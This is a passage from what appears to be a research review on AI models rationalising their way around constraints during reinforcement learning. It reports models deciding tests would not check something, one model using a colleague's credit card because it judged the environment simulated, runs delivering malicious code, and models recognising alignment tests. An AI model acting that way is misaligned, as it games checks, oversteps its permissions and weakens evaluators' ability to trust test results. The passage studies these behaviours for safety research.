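These environments change what a model gains from a convenient conclusion, rather than teaching it to list readings or weigh evidence. They reward only giving up, so the model gains nothing by deciding that a rule doesn't apply. The result therefore fits the view that models reason in a biased way in order to finish the task. But a model's score could also improve because giving up early leaves it with less to justify, even if it weighs evidence no more fairly than before.

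### No known cause

Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the problem but found no definite one. Across five models, a classifier flagged roughly 2 to 4% of RL training episodes for mild biased reasoning, where the model recognised a constraint and then argued its way around it. In Mythos 5's training, the most common form was deciding that the tests wouldn't check something, which made up 42% of the flagged episodes. Only 0.5% involved arguing that the situation wasn't real.

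These rates fell or stayed about level during training. If RL had consistently rewarded biased reasoning, they should have risen, as they did in Howe and Carroll's experiments on a small model. But the classifier could find only reasoning that the model wrote down, and the rates didn't match the test scores well. Mythos 5.1's rate stayed at about 2.5%, slightly higher than Mythos 5's late in training, yet Mythos 5.1 did much better in the 12 scenarios.

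A separate search looked for episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. This happened in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, mostly in computer tasks whose intended solution was broken. In one, the model used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket, on the grounds that it was in a sandbox anyway. It was in fact in a sandbox, as models generally are in such training. In a group of these tasks, the rate of such behaviour fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of the tasks.

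The newer models may also have behaved better because they recognised the tests. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 exercises, the share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer Claude models suspected that their alignment was being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement this explained.

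Anthropic's 12 scenarios are a different test, but they are also simulated, so the same doubt applies. According to cheema, researchers in the company's general audits examined models' internal activity for signs that awareness of being tested had influenced a choice. They found such signs in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for the newer Mythos 5.2.

### Does any of this improve detection?

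Puri and colleagues, Saparina and Lapata, and Amin and colleagues measure how many valid answers a model gives, how accurate its confidence is, or how well it predicts unseen responses. None of them test whether their training helps a model detect that it is locked in. In each case the model has all the evidence from the start, so nothing arrives later to contradict its first reading. Anthropic's scores come closer, because its scenarios include evidence that a model might explain away. But they measure how biased the reasoning is, and a model could become less biased without getting better at noticing when it is biased.

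Listing readings might still help indirectly. A model that has written "embolism" early in its reasoning can compare later findings with it, which would help if it would otherwise not have thought of that illness. Listing would help much less if the model interprets each new finding in favour of its first choice.

The medical version of Puri and colleagues' model would suit the direct test of detection outlined earlier because it already outputs a confidence for each diagnosis. Researchers could test it on MedEinst patients who were not in its training data, withhold the decisive line of each patient's history until late in the case, and compare the results with those of a copy trained with ordinary RL.
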